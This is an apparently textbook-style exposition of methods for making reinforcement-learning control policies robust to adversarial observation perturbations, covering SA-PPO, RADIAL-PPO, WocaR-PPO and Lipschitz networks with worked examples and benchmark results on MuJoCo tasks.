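Gaussian noise is also a mild test. Li and colleagues' undefended Hopper policies withstood random noise but collapsed under SA-RL, a learned attack, so a policy that improves under Gaussian noise may not improve under a learned attack.

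To explain the improvement, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured the size of the network's weights by multiplying the norms of its layers, where a layer's norm is how much it can magnify its input. This product limits how far the mean action can move when an attack changes the observation. On Lorenz it tended to fall as the entropy coefficient rose, and on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it fell and then rose again, matching the pattern in robustness. This evidence is still a correlation across five coefficients on two systems.

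They also measured Fisher information, which here describes how strongly the action distribution reacts to small changes in the network's weights. More robust policies tended to have lower values. But for a Gaussian policy, this quantity is the squared gradient of the mean with respect to the weights, divided by σ². Doubling σ cuts it to a quarter even if the mean network is unchanged, so a low value does not prove that the means respond more smoothly. The values also varied greatly between states, with extremely high values in a few. An average over states can hide such weak spots, which an adversary would look for.

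### Weight decay

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Unlike the entropy bonus for a Gaussian policy, it acts directly on the mean network. Smaller weights usually make the output change less when the input changes. With ReLU or tanh activations, the size of the output change is at most the size of the input change times the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices.

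The guarantee is hard to make useful on Hopper. If each of the observation's 11 coordinates can change by up to 0.075, the observation can move by a distance of up to 0.075 × √11, or about 0.25. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 2, their product is 12, so the vector of mean torques could in principle move by 3.0, although each torque only ranges from −1 to 1. To guarantee a movement of at most 0.1, the product would have to be below about 0.4, and a network that responds so weakly might not keep the robot upright. The true movement is usually much smaller than the guaranteed limit, because the input that one layer magnifies most is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most.

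Weight decay also has a bias that favours protection against random noise over protection against an adversary. Suppose ten sensors report the same quantity, and the best torque is equal to that quantity. The policy could use one sensor with a weight of 1, or all ten with weights of 0.1:

| | One sensor | Ten sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.1 |
| Typical torque error from independent noise of size 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
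| Largest torque error under a budget of 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Weight decay favours the solution that uses all ten sensors, which averages out independent noise. This does not weaken the adversary, because it can push all ten readings in the same direction. A test with sensor noise would therefore show a threefold improvement even though the worst case had not changed.

Two policies can have the same sum of squared weights but very different worst cases. For example, a policy with a single weight of 1 has a sum of squares of 1, and a policy with eleven weights of 0.30 has a sum of 0.99. Under a budget of 0.075 per coordinate, a perturbation can shift the first policy's torque by 0.075 and the second's by about 0.25. At least in a linear policy, the worst-case shift under this kind of budget depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which ordinary weight decay does not penalise.

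Weight decay shrinks weights that help the robot catch itself in the same way as weights that merely react to noise, and the PPO loss has to restore the useful ones. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues mention earlier work in which limiting the sensitivity of a single layer was enough to compete with leading methods on a standard benchmark. Such a selective limit might reduce return less than shrinking every weight, but good benchmark performance with unperturbed observations is not evidence of robustness to perturbed ones.

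### Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. It can act on the hidden units or on the observation itself.

Dropping parts of the observation resembles sensor failure more than a small perturbation. If a normalised reading of 1.5 becomes 0, the error is 20 times the usual perturbation budget for Hopper. The dropped readings are also chosen at random, so training prepares the policy for missing readings rather than for the most harmful combination of small errors.

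For a linear policy trained with a squared error, the average effect of dropout on the inputs has a simple formula. If each input disappears with probability q, and the program scales up the remaining ones to compensate, dropout adds

q/(1 − q) × sum of (weight × input)²

to the loss. With q = 0.1 the factor is 0.11. This is weight decay with a stronger penalty on inputs that tend to be large, and it has the same bias. In the example with ten sensors, it would again favour spreading the weight evenly, which reduces the effect of independent noise but not the effect of an attack.

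Dropout also interferes with PPO's clipping. Suppose the policy's mean foot torque was 0.30 during data collection and falls to 0.20 during the update because different units are dropped. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a recorded torque of 0.50, the probability ratio is then 0.54, well below the clip limit of 0.8, even though no weight has changed. If the action's advantage is negative, clipping sets its gradient to zero, so the sample contributes nothing to that policy adjustment. Storing which units were dropped and reusing the same selection in the update avoids this, but the ratio then compares old and new versions of that thinned network, not of the full network that will control the robot.

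## Penalising changes of action under perturbed observations

Zhang and colleagues add a smoothness penalty to PPO's training loss and call the result SA-PPO, short for state-adversarial PPO. Unlike weight decay and dropout, which act on a network's weights and units, the penalty measures how far a false observation can move the action. They derived it from their bound on the return that an attacker can remove.

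### From the bound to the loss

The bound is a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a true observation s and an allowed false observation ŝ. Training can't change the constant, so the penalty only needs to reduce the distance.

Zhang and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to replace this distance with the KL divergence, and they drop the square root. Without the root, doubling the shift that a false observation causes in a mean torque quadruples the divergence, so training mainly reduces the largest shifts and does little to reduce small ones.

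The bound also takes the maximum over all states, which cannot be computed from recorded data. The penalty replaces it with a sum over the states recorded in each round. This sum can stay small even if perturbations change the policy's actions sharply in a few states, so the original theorem guarantees little about the trained policy. Andam and colleagues' later version of the bound fits this step better because it depends only on the average distance over visited states. If the worst-case divergence averages 0.125 over those states, the average distance is at most √(0.125/2), or 0.25.

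The general formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians involves both means and both spreads. PPO's spread σ usually doesn't depend on the observation, so it is the same at s and ŝ, and the terms that compare the spreads cancel. This leaves

penalty at s = maximum over ŝ in B(s) of ½ × sum over joints of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²

where B(s) is the set of observations within the budget. The last step is to add the average penalty to the usual loss:

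SA-PPO loss = PPO loss + λ × mean penalty over the recorded states

(The paper's algorithm listing minimises PPO's clipped objective instead of maximising it, which must be a sign error.) The same network computes μ(s) and μ(ŝ), so changing its weights to bring the two means together can also change the action at the true observation. The PPO loss has to counteract the changes that reduce reward.

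Zhang and colleagues took their other settings from earlier work on plain PPO and tried six values of λ between 0.003 and 1. They also raised the budget ε gradually during training. On Hopper, it grew from 0 to 0.075 over the first three quarters of the 976 training rounds. The penalty grows roughly with the square of ε, so halfway through that rise, when ε is 0.0375, the penalty has about a quarter of its final strength. The robot can therefore learn to hop before the penalty becomes strict.

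### A policy with one input

For the earlier policy with mean k·s and spread 0.5, the worst false observation lies at either end of the budget. With a budget of 0.05, the penalty is

(k × 0.05)² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.005 × k²

The penalty is 2.0 at a slope of k = 20 and 0.08 at k = 4, so reducing the slope to a fifth reduces the penalty to a twenty-fifth. The penalty's gradient also shrinks as the slope falls, from 0.2 per unit of slope at k = 20 to 0.04 at k = 4, so a modest reward for responding to s is enough to stop the slope from falling further.

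With a single input, the smoothness penalty is just weight decay, but with several inputs the two differ. For a linear policy, the largest movement of the mean is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the smoothness penalty grows with the square of that sum. Weight decay is almost the same for the two policies compared earlier, one with a single weight of 1 and the other with eleven weights of 0.30, although an attacker could move the second policy's torque 3.3 times as far. The smoothness penalty is about 11 times as large for the second policy.

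### Searching for the worst observation

To compute the penalty, the program has to find the ŝ that moves the action most, which is the same search as in the MAD attack. The search can't start at s, because the gradient there is zero, but moving ŝ slightly away from s is enough to start it. In the one-input example with k = 20, the gradient is 1,600 × (ŝ − s), which is 1.6 at a distance of 0.001.

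Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) provides the push by adding random noise to each step:

new ŝ = old ŝ + η × gradient + √(2η/β) × random noise

If a step takes ŝ outside the budget, the program moves it back inside. η is the step size and β controls the noise. Zhang and colleagues take ten steps with η equal to a tenth of the budget.

Their noise setting needs care when copied. The formula treats β as an inverse temperature, and they set it to 0.00001. Taken literally, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about 39 on Hopper, more than 500 times the budget, which would overwhelm the gradient. It seems much more likely that 0.00001 is the temperature itself, which gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0004, enough to move away from the clean observation without hiding the gradient.

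SGLD is not guaranteed to find the maximum divergence. In the foot torque example used for MAD, raising the torque gave a divergence of 0.18 and lowering it gave 0.125. If the noise starts the search downwards, it may stop at 0.125 and miss the true maximum. The search always returns a value at or below the true maximum, so training can lower that value without lowering the maximum. In the worst case, the network could learn a response with narrow spikes that a ten-step search tends to miss.

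Ten steps require ten extra gradient calculations for each state, but Zhang and colleagues note that total training time grows by much less than a factor of ten, because the simulator takes most of the time and the policy network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

### Bounding the response

Convex relaxation approaches the maximum from above. It computes a value that no observation in the budget can exceed, and training lowers that value.

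The network's non-linear units make the exact maximisation hard. For example, the graph of a unit that outputs max(0, z), with z between −1 and 2, is a bent line. The relaxation allows every output between this bent line and the straight line that joins its two ends. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.67. The set of allowed outputs is now convex, so a program can bound the network's output efficiently. The bound holds for the real network because the set includes every real output.

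Linear relaxation can give much tighter bounds than passing intervals from layer to layer. Suppose two units both receive x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, both output max(0, x), and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, whereas a linear relaxation expresses both in terms of x and gives zero.

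Intervals require the least computation, about twice that of an ordinary pass through the network, but Zhang and colleagues avoided relying on them alone because other researchers had found such training unstable. They combined intervals with a tighter relaxation that requires a few times the computation of an ordinary pass. Minimising the upper bound guarantees only that the true penalty is no larger than the bound, although they say it guarantees that training minimises the original penalty. If the bound is loose, training may flatten a response that no attacker could have exploited with a false observation.

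The relaxation also yields certified limits for the finished policy. These are the limits on the KL divergence that a false observation can cause:

| Task | Plain PPO | SA-PPO with relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.2 | 0.123 |
| Walker2d | 31.6 | 0.098 |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.53 |

The bounds for plain PPO come from a tighter method than those for SA-PPO, so the comparison if anything favours plain PPO. However, the plain policies' actions may change far less than their very large bounds allow.

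On Hopper, a divergence of 0.123 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.196. When γ = 0.99, the general bound on lost return is informative only for distances below 0.01, so even this certificate does not limit how much return an attack can remove. In practice, the strongest attack of 2020 did reduce the score of SA-PPO with relaxation by 67%, from 3,704 to 1,224.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to DDPG, an algorithm whose policy is deterministic, so the certificates are in units of torque. On Hopper, a false observation could move any one torque by at most 0.041 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a limit of 1.794 for plain DDPG. An attack still reduced the return from 3,128 to 1,202. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the certified limit was 0.787, yet no attack lowered the return from its maximum of 1,000. How much a given change of action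 lowers the return depends on the task and the moment, which the penalty doesn't take into account.

### Widening the spread

Training can also reduce the KL divergence by widening the spread, which doesn't help a robot that applies only the mean torque. The table shows the size of this effect for the one-input policy with an observation error of 0.05.

| Slope k | Spread σ | Movement of the mean | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
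|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Doubling the spread cuts the penalty from 2.0 to 0.5, although the mean still moves by 1.0. Increasing the spread to 2.5 lowers the penalty as much as reducing the slope to 4. The lower penalty is consistent with the theory for a policy that keeps drawing random actions, because its action distributions overlap more when the spread is larger.

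SA-PPO might be able to reduce its penalty by widening σ, but the paper gives two descriptions of which parameters the penalty trains. The formula treats the penalty as a function of the mean network's weights alone, so σ is a constant and the penalty gives no incentive to widen it. The full algorithm minimises the penalty over all the policy's parameters, which normally include σ. A programmer can ensure that the penalty does not widen σ by blocking its gradient with respect to σ.

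If the gradient reaches σ, the penalty acts like an additional entropy bonus. Raising σ by 1% lowers a divergence of 2.0 by about 0.04, which reduces the loss by 0.004 at λ = 0.1. The same increase adds 0.01 to the entropy, which reduces the loss by 0.0001 at an entropy weight of 0.01. In this example, the penalty pushes σ up 40 times as strongly as the ordinary bonus does. This effect weakens as the means become steadier, and at a slope of 4 it is only 1.6 times as strong as the bonus. The PPO loss opposes both terms, because a robot falls over when its torques are very random.

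An entropy bonus changes the strength of the penalty even when the penalty treats σ as a constant. If the bonus keeps the spread at 1.0 when it would otherwise have settled at 0.5, the penalty for any given movement of the mean is a quarter as large, as if λ had been divided by four. If the spread instead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 during training, the penalty for a slope of 4 rises from 0.08 to 0.32, so a fixed λ becomes stricter over time. Two experiments with the same λ but different entropy weights therefore don't constrain the mean network equally.

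Testing with only the mean action shows whether the mean network has become steadier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe such tests in *ATLA robust RL*, the code documentation for their follow-up paper. With random actions switched off, SA-PPO had a higher return under attack than plain PPO on all four tasks, for example 2,908 against 1,086 on Walker2d. The gain can't come from random actions at test time, although a wider spread of actions may still have influenced training.

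### The results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested PPO and SA-PPO with random noise, the critic attack, MAD, robust Sarsa, and a combination of MAD and robust Sarsa. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.075 on the other tasks. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | Method | Natural return | Return under MAD | Worst attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 734 |
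| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| | SA-PPO, relaxation | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 4,912 | 4,756 | 2,468 |
| | SA-PPO, relaxation | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 884 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 6,624 | 6,586 | 6,074 |
| | SA-PPO, relaxation | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,690 |

The penalty roughly doubled the worst attacked return on Hopper and more than doubled it on Walker2d, but SA-PPO with SGLD still lost 60% of its return on Hopper and 50% on Walker2d. On Humanoid it lost only 8%, compared with 83% for plain PPO. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because every attack used here works one step at a time. In tests that included the learned SA-RL attack, which came a year later, SA-PPO's worst attacked return on Hopper was 1,076.

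SA-PPO loses little return on any of the three tasks under MAD, which targets the quantity that SA-PPO penalises. Robust Sarsa still finds damaging actions among the small changes that remain possible. On Hopper, the relaxation version loses 7% of its return under MAD but 67% under Robust Sarsa, so testing with MAD alone would have understated the loss.

SGLD has no guarantee, but its worst return under attack was higher than relaxation's on all three tasks, plausibly because relaxation also penalises changes that no real observation can cause, which leaves the policy less freedom to correct its balance. However, each row describes a single policy, and returns varied a lot between episodes. On Walker2d, the standard deviation under the strongest attack was 1,205 for SGLD and 667 for relaxation. The ranking of the two solvers is therefore much less certain than the gain of either over plain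 PPO.

The box plots of the repeated training runs are better evidence of that gain. Under the strongest attack, SA-PPO's median and both quartiles were higher than PPO's. Zhang and colleagues state in their code documentation that the table reports the policies with the median attacked return, so it shows roughly what one training run should produce. When they varied the budget, SA-PPO's worst attacked return was higher than PPO's at every value.

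In repeated runs without an attack, SA-PPO performed almost as well as plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d and consistently better on Humanoid. The gain on Humanoid calls for some caution because plain PPO was sensitive to its settings on that task. With the settings from earlier work, plain PPO reached only about 2,000 after 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues found settings that raised this to about 5,000, whereas SA-PPO did well with either set. The penalty may therefore help on Humanoid partly by making training less sensitive to a poor step size.

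On some tasks, however, SA-PPO has a lower natural return than plain PPO. In the 2021 results, it scored 3,632 on HalfCheetah, about half of plain PPO's 7,117, and 4,292 on Ant, against 5,687 for plain PPO.

### Smoothness as an aid to learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, but mainly to learn from less data. A simulated robot obeys physical laws, so nearby states usually lead to nearby next states, and they argue that a good policy should then choose similar actions in similar states. Penalising abrupt changes in action steers training away from the many networks that violate this, so there are fewer to search through. They treat robustness to measurement error as a further benefit.

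They call the method SR²L. For random policies it measures the change in the action distribution by averaging the KL divergence in both directions:

½ × KL(policy at s, policy at ŝ) + ½ × KL(policy at ŝ, policy at s)

When the spread doesn't depend on the observation, the KL divergence is the same in both directions, and SR²L's penalty is identical to SA-PPO's. The two methods differ when the network also computes the spread from the observation. In the earlier example with spreads of 0.2 and 0.1, SR²L would use 0.56, the average of the two directions.

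Shen and colleagues added the penalty to TRPO, which sets a firm limit on the average divergence between the old and new policies. Each update maximises the estimated performance minus λ times the smoothness penalty, subject to that limit. The limit therefore also restricts how fast the penalty can change the policy. If all recorded values of s in the one-input example are 1 or −1, the spread is 0.5 and the limit is 0.01, one update can move the mean by at most about 0.07. Reducing the slope from 20 to 4 then takes at least 227 updates.

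SA-PPO has no such limit on the penalty. PPO's clip applies only to the PPO part of the loss, so the penalty still has a gradient when the probability ratio leaves the clip range. With a large λ, a round of training could therefore change the policy by much more than the clip range suggests. Gradually increasing the budget is probably important for avoiding this.

SR²L can also smooth the critic instead of the policy. In the DDPG version, the added term is the largest value of (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))² over perturbed states ŝ within the budget, where Q is the learned action value. A smoother critic gives the policy gentler gradients, but this limits the policy's response to perturbations only indirectly. The added term also penalises real differences in value, for instance between a lean from which the robot can recover and a slightly larger one from which it can't.

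Shen and colleagues report that SR²L improved both sample efficiency and robustness on MuJoCo tasks. Their argument from physics has an obvious exception at contact with the ground, where a leg about to land may need a very different torque from one that has just landed, even though the two states are close together. The SA-PPO results may reflect both the benefit of smoothness and the harm it does at contact, since the natural return rose by about 1,350 on Humanoid and fell by about 3,490 on HalfCheetah. The argument from physics is not enough to predict whether the return will rise or fall on a given task.

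### Building the limit into the network

A penalty discourages large responses in the states recorded during training, but the policy may still respond sharply in other states. A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit can't do so in any state, because its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant.

In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use such a network for tasks with a finite set of actions. They measure both movements by the coordinate that changes most, which matches the usual budget, and their network has K = 1. Each unit adds a trained constant to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and sums them with weights. These weights are fixed in advance at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, with ρ between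 0 and 1.

For example, with ρ = 0.5, inputs of 0.3 and −0.8, and constants of 0.1 and 0.2, the sums are 0.4 and −0.6. The sorted absolute values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4. If an attacker changes the inputs to 0.35 and −0.85, the output becomes 0.4375. The output changes by 0.0375, which is less than the 0.05 change in each input.

In general, a layer's output can't move more than the input that moves most. Adding a constant doesn't change the size of a movement, taking absolute values can't enlarge it, and sorting can't enlarge the largest movement among the inputs. The weighted sum can't enlarge it either, because the weights are positive and add up to at most 1. Stacking layers preserves this limit, whereas in an ordinary network the layers' norms multiply.

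The network gives each action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best score by at most ε and raise the second-best by at most ε, so the action cannot change if the perturbation is smaller than half the gap between them. For example, if the two best scores are 0.50 and 0.30, no perturbation below 0.10 can change the action. The program computes this certified bound directly from the scores, without search or relaxation.

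The Lipschitz network is difficult to train directly with reinforcement learning. Every layer produces non-negative values, which accumulate from layer to layer unless the program subtracts their average, and that average keeps shifting while the agent explores. Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary network, with any algorithm, and record its actions without an attack. They then train the Lipschitz network to copy those actions. A second loss term widens the gap between the two best scores wherever the copy agrees with the original and the gap is below a threshold. PPO could supply the original policy, but the robust network never trains with PPO's loss.

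Nie and colleagues aim for a safe distance of at least ε in every state, so that no attack within the budget could lower the return. If the states form a continuous range, no useful policy can fully achieve this, because it has to switch from one action to another somewhere, and right beside the switch the gap between the two actions' scores is close to zero. For the guarantee to hold in every state that occurs, those states must all lie away from the switching points.

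They report the strongest results of the methods they compared, especially for large perturbations. They also argue that a smoothness penalty can limit what a network can express and so reduce performance. A built-in Lipschitz limit also restricts the network, and in one respect more severely, because it applies everywhere, whereas SA-PPO can keep a steep response in the few states where the added reward outweighs the penalty.

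The rule about score gaps doesn't apply to Hopper, whose torques are continuous, but the same kind of network could compute the mean torques, with its output multiplied by a chosen K. With K = 4 and a budget of 0.05, no mean could move by more than 0.2 at any observation, including those that training never reached. This matches the slope of 4 in the one-input example, and widening the spread would not loosen the limit. The designer would then have to choose K instead of λ, and a robot that needs a steeper response to keep its balance would fall no matter how long it trained.

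Spectral normalisation, an older technique that Nie and colleagues list among Lipschitz networks, limits how much each layer's weight matrix can magnify its input. The limit applies to straight-line distance, which suits a budget per coordinate less well. Hopper's 11 readings can together move by up to 0.25, so if every layer has a norm of 1, the vector of mean torques can also move by up to 0.25. For the older Ant task, with 111 readings and a budget of 0.15, the limit is 1.58, which is too loose to be much use for torques between −1 and 1.

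## Penalties built on worst-case loss and worst-case value

SA-PPO's smoothness penalty measures how far a false observation can move the action, but not how much that change reduces the reward. A foot torque that is off by 0.1 might make no difference while Hopper is in the air and cause a fall when it lands, yet the penalty is the same in both cases.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the problem with an agent that has to walk home. Two routes are safe when the observations are accurate, but one passes right beside a bomb. Training with a smoothness penalty can make the agent's deviations equally small on both routes, but even a very small deviation can be fatal beside the bomb. A penalty on changes of action gives the agent no reason to prefer the safer route.

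### RADIAL-PPO

Oikarinen and colleagues use the advantage, which PPO already estimates, to account for the consequences of actions. Their method, RADIAL ("robust adversarial loss"), bounds the policy network's outputs for every observation within the budget by passing intervals through the network. This form of convex relaxation needs the least computation. RADIAL then uses these bounds to calculate the lowest and highest probability that each recorded action could have.

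If an action has a positive advantage, the worst false observation is one that makes it less likely, so RADIAL-PPO uses the lowest possible probability. If the advantage is negative, it uses the highest. The program then computes PPO's clipped objective with

r̂ = worst-case probability of the action / its probability under the old policy

in place of the usual ratio r. On the MuJoCo tasks, half of the total loss is the ordinary PPO loss and half is this adversarial version. An action with an advantage of −20 counts ten times as much as one with an advantage of −2, so training works hardest on the changes of action that would cost most.

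Suppose a policy in some state goes left with probability 0.60 and right with probability 0.40, and has not changed since it collected the data. The network computes a score for each action, and a false observation can move each score by at most 0.3. The bounds on the probabilities are then:

| Action | Probability | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

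If left has an advantage of 2 and right an advantage of −3, RADIAL-PPO uses probabilities of 0.45 for left and 0.55 for right. The average objective falls from 0 to −0.75. The two probabilities add up to 1, but there may be no observation that produces them. If every error that raises one score by 0.3 also raises the other by 0.3, the real probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.40, and the loss penalises a shift that cannot occur.

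The probabilities RADIAL-PPO uses need not add up to 1. PPO's advantages are noisy estimates, so both actions can appear better than average. With estimates of 2 and 1, RADIAL-PPO uses the lowest probability for each action, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to 0.72. No single observation can make both actions less likely, because the agent must take one of them. The objective comes to 1.17, but the lowest value a real perturbation within these bounds could produce is 1.38. The adversarial loss is therefore a pessimistic upper bound on the loss under attack.

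The same thing happens with continuous torques. For example, a false observation might be able to move the mean foot torque from 0.30 to anywhere between 0.20 and 0.42. If a recorded torque of 0.50 had a positive advantage, the program computes its probability density with the mean at 0.20, the end of the range farthest from 0.50. For a recorded torque of 0.10 with a positive advantage, it puts the mean at 0.42. Two samples from the same state can therefore be scored against different false observations.

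RADIAL-PPO also loosens PPO's limit on policy updates, because the clip now applies to the worst-case ratio. In the two-action example with c = 0.2, the adversarial loss keeps raising the probability of left until its lowest value reaches 0.72. If each score can still move by 0.3, the actual probability is then about 0.82, or 1.37 times the old one. The ordinary half of the loss has no gradient there, so it does not bring the probability back down.

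A more basic limitation is that RADIAL-PPO's advantage is calculated as if all observations from the next step onwards were true. It reflects the danger of stepping towards the bomb, because ordinary training records the explosion, but it leaves out the danger of standing next to the bomb when the only risk is that the next observation might be false.

### RADIAL-PPO's original results

In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues tested agents on three MuJoCo tasks with the MAD attack, which searches for the perturbation that most changes the agent's action. The perturbation budget in training was 0.075 on Hopper and Walker2d and 0.15 on HalfCheetah. Each result is an average over 50 episodes.

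| Task | Method | Natural return | MAD, ε = 0.075 | MAD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 2,741 | 1,524 | 970 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,635 | 1,283 | 670 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
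| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

At the budgets used in training, RADIAL-PPO clearly beat SA-PPO only on Walker2d. Their scores on Hopper were within the margin of error, and SA-PPO scored higher on HalfCheetah. RADIAL-PPO trained for 4.1 million steps, the first quarter with ordinary PPO, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO for about 2 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d. Training RADIAL-PPO took about 1.5 hours on a desktop processor, roughly two-thirds of SA-PPO's time, because it uses only intervals.

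MAD was already known to be a weak test, and these experiments did not include the robust Sarsa attack, which was available. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried an attack that plans three steps ahead with a learned model of the simulator. Under this attack, RADIAL-PPO's returns were 4,350 on Walker2d and 3,439 on Hopper, close to its returns under MAD. But the attack tries to push the robot off its expected path, which need not reduce the reward, and they say its objective could be improved.

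They also trained PPO on ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. The policies trained on 200 levels and were then tested on the full range. In Fruitbot, an attack that changed pixels by up to 5/255 reduced plain PPO's score on the full range from 26.1 to 8.5. RADIAL-PPO's score fell only from 26.1 to 25.8, although it had been trained against changes of only up to 1/255. In Jumper, RADIAL-PPO did worse than plain PPO on the training levels without an attack, scoring 6.6 compared with 8.7. RADIAL-PPO also took about eight hours to train, while plain PPO took four. The attack tried only to change the action, so these scores are little evidence of how well the policies would withstand an attacker who aims at the reward.

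For games with a few separate actions, Oikarinen and colleagues also designed a loss that penalises overlap between the output ranges of two actions, weighted by how much worse one action is than the other. With A3C, an older relative of PPO, this version scored 1,037 in BankHeist without an attack, compared with 760 for the version based on worst-case probabilities. Some of that gap may be because the bounds are pessimistic. The overlap version needs a separate output for each action, so it can't be used for Hopper's torques.

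### Learning a worst-case value

Liang and colleagues directly address attacks on later steps. Their method, WocaR-PPO (from "worst-case-aware robust"), learns to estimate the total reward a policy would receive if an adversary perturbed every future observation.

The program first works out which actions an adversary could induce in a state. For a robot that applies the mean torque, convex relaxation gives a lower and an upper limit for each torque, and the induced set contains every combination within those limits. A second critic then learns the worst-case action value W, which satisfies

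W(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a) + γ × minimum of W(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that an adversary could induce in s′

This is the Bellman equation for the action values of a policy under attack, but it minimises over induced actions instead of false observations. Liang and colleagues prove that, with the exact sets of induced actions, its solution is the policy's true worst-case value. Because the equation uses the mean action, it remains informative for a deterministic controller, unlike the bound based on total variation distance.

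In this example, two routes start at a fork, and a false observation later on can make the agent swerve. The rewards are invented and undiscounted.

| Route | Reward if it goes straight | Reward if it swerves | Ordinary value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the bomb | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Across open ground | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Ordinary PPO learns to take the short route beside the bomb. The worst-case critic values that route at −100 because swerving is in the induced set, so a policy trained to raise W takes the open route. If training makes the network steady enough that no allowed observation causes a swerve beside the bomb, the short route's worst-case value rises to 10 and the route becomes the better choice again.

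### Why the training needs no attacks

A false observation affects the world only through the action, so the simulator responds to an induced foot torque of 0.20 exactly as it would if the policy had chosen that torque without an attack. Ordinary training data are therefore enough to learn W. Each recorded step supplies a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the program accounts for the attack only when it computes the minimum in the next state. It finds this minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which take 18% of the training time.

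This avoids training an attacker, but the critic's accuracy still depends on what the robot has experienced. An adversary might drive the robot into awkward postures that it rarely reaches in normal training, where the critic's value estimates are unreliable. Taking a minimum makes this worse because it tends to select actions whose value the critic has underestimated. PPO's random torques help because they produce data on actions near the mean, where most of the induced set usually lies.

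The relaxation also makes the induced set too large. For instance, it can combine the worst foot torque with the worst thigh torque even if they require different observations. With an exact critic, this makes W a lower bound on the true worst-case value, but the learned W does not guarantee this bound. In tests on Walker2d and Ant, the learned W rose and fell with the actual return under attack, but on a different scale, partly because the program normalises rewards during training.

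### The rest of WocaR-PPO's loss

The policy's loss uses W inside the clipped objective, where it replaces the advantage A with

A + λ × W(s, a)

Liang and colleagues raise λ, the weight on worst-case value, from 0 to 0.8 during training on three tasks and from 0 to 0.5 on Ant, so the robot can learn to move before worst-case value has much influence.

The formula adds a value to an advantage, which can make a bad action look good. Suppose two actions have worst-case values of 100 and 98. With λ = 0.8, the formula adds 80 to one advantage and 78.4 to the other, although only the difference of 1.6 matters for choosing between them. An action with an advantage of −20 would then be treated as if its advantage were about 60. The part shared by both actions averages out over many samples at the start of a round, but it adds noise and changes which side of PPO's clip applies. Subtracting the state's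 average worst-case value would avoid this. Normalised rewards reduce the problem in practice.

WocaR-PPO also includes SA-PPO's smoothness penalty, multiplied by a weight for the importance of each state. In general this weight is the gap between the best and the worst action value in that state. In Pong, for example, it is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and small when the choice of action hardly matters. PPO's critic doesn't estimate action values, so WocaR-PPO uses

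importance of s = V(s) − minimum of W(s, a) over all actions

In the example with two routes, this gives 110 beside the bomb and 2 on open ground, so the smoothness penalty is 55 times as strong where a swerve would be fatal. The full method can therefore protect the agent either by guiding it to a safer route or by keeping its action steady on a dangerous one.

### WocaR-PPO's original results

In 2022, Liang and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks at the usual budgets, using random noise, MAD, robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD as attacks. For SA-RL and PA-AD, they trained 100 attackers of each type and kept the most harmful. Each cell shows the natural return followed by the worst return under attack.

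| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (ε = 0.075) | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
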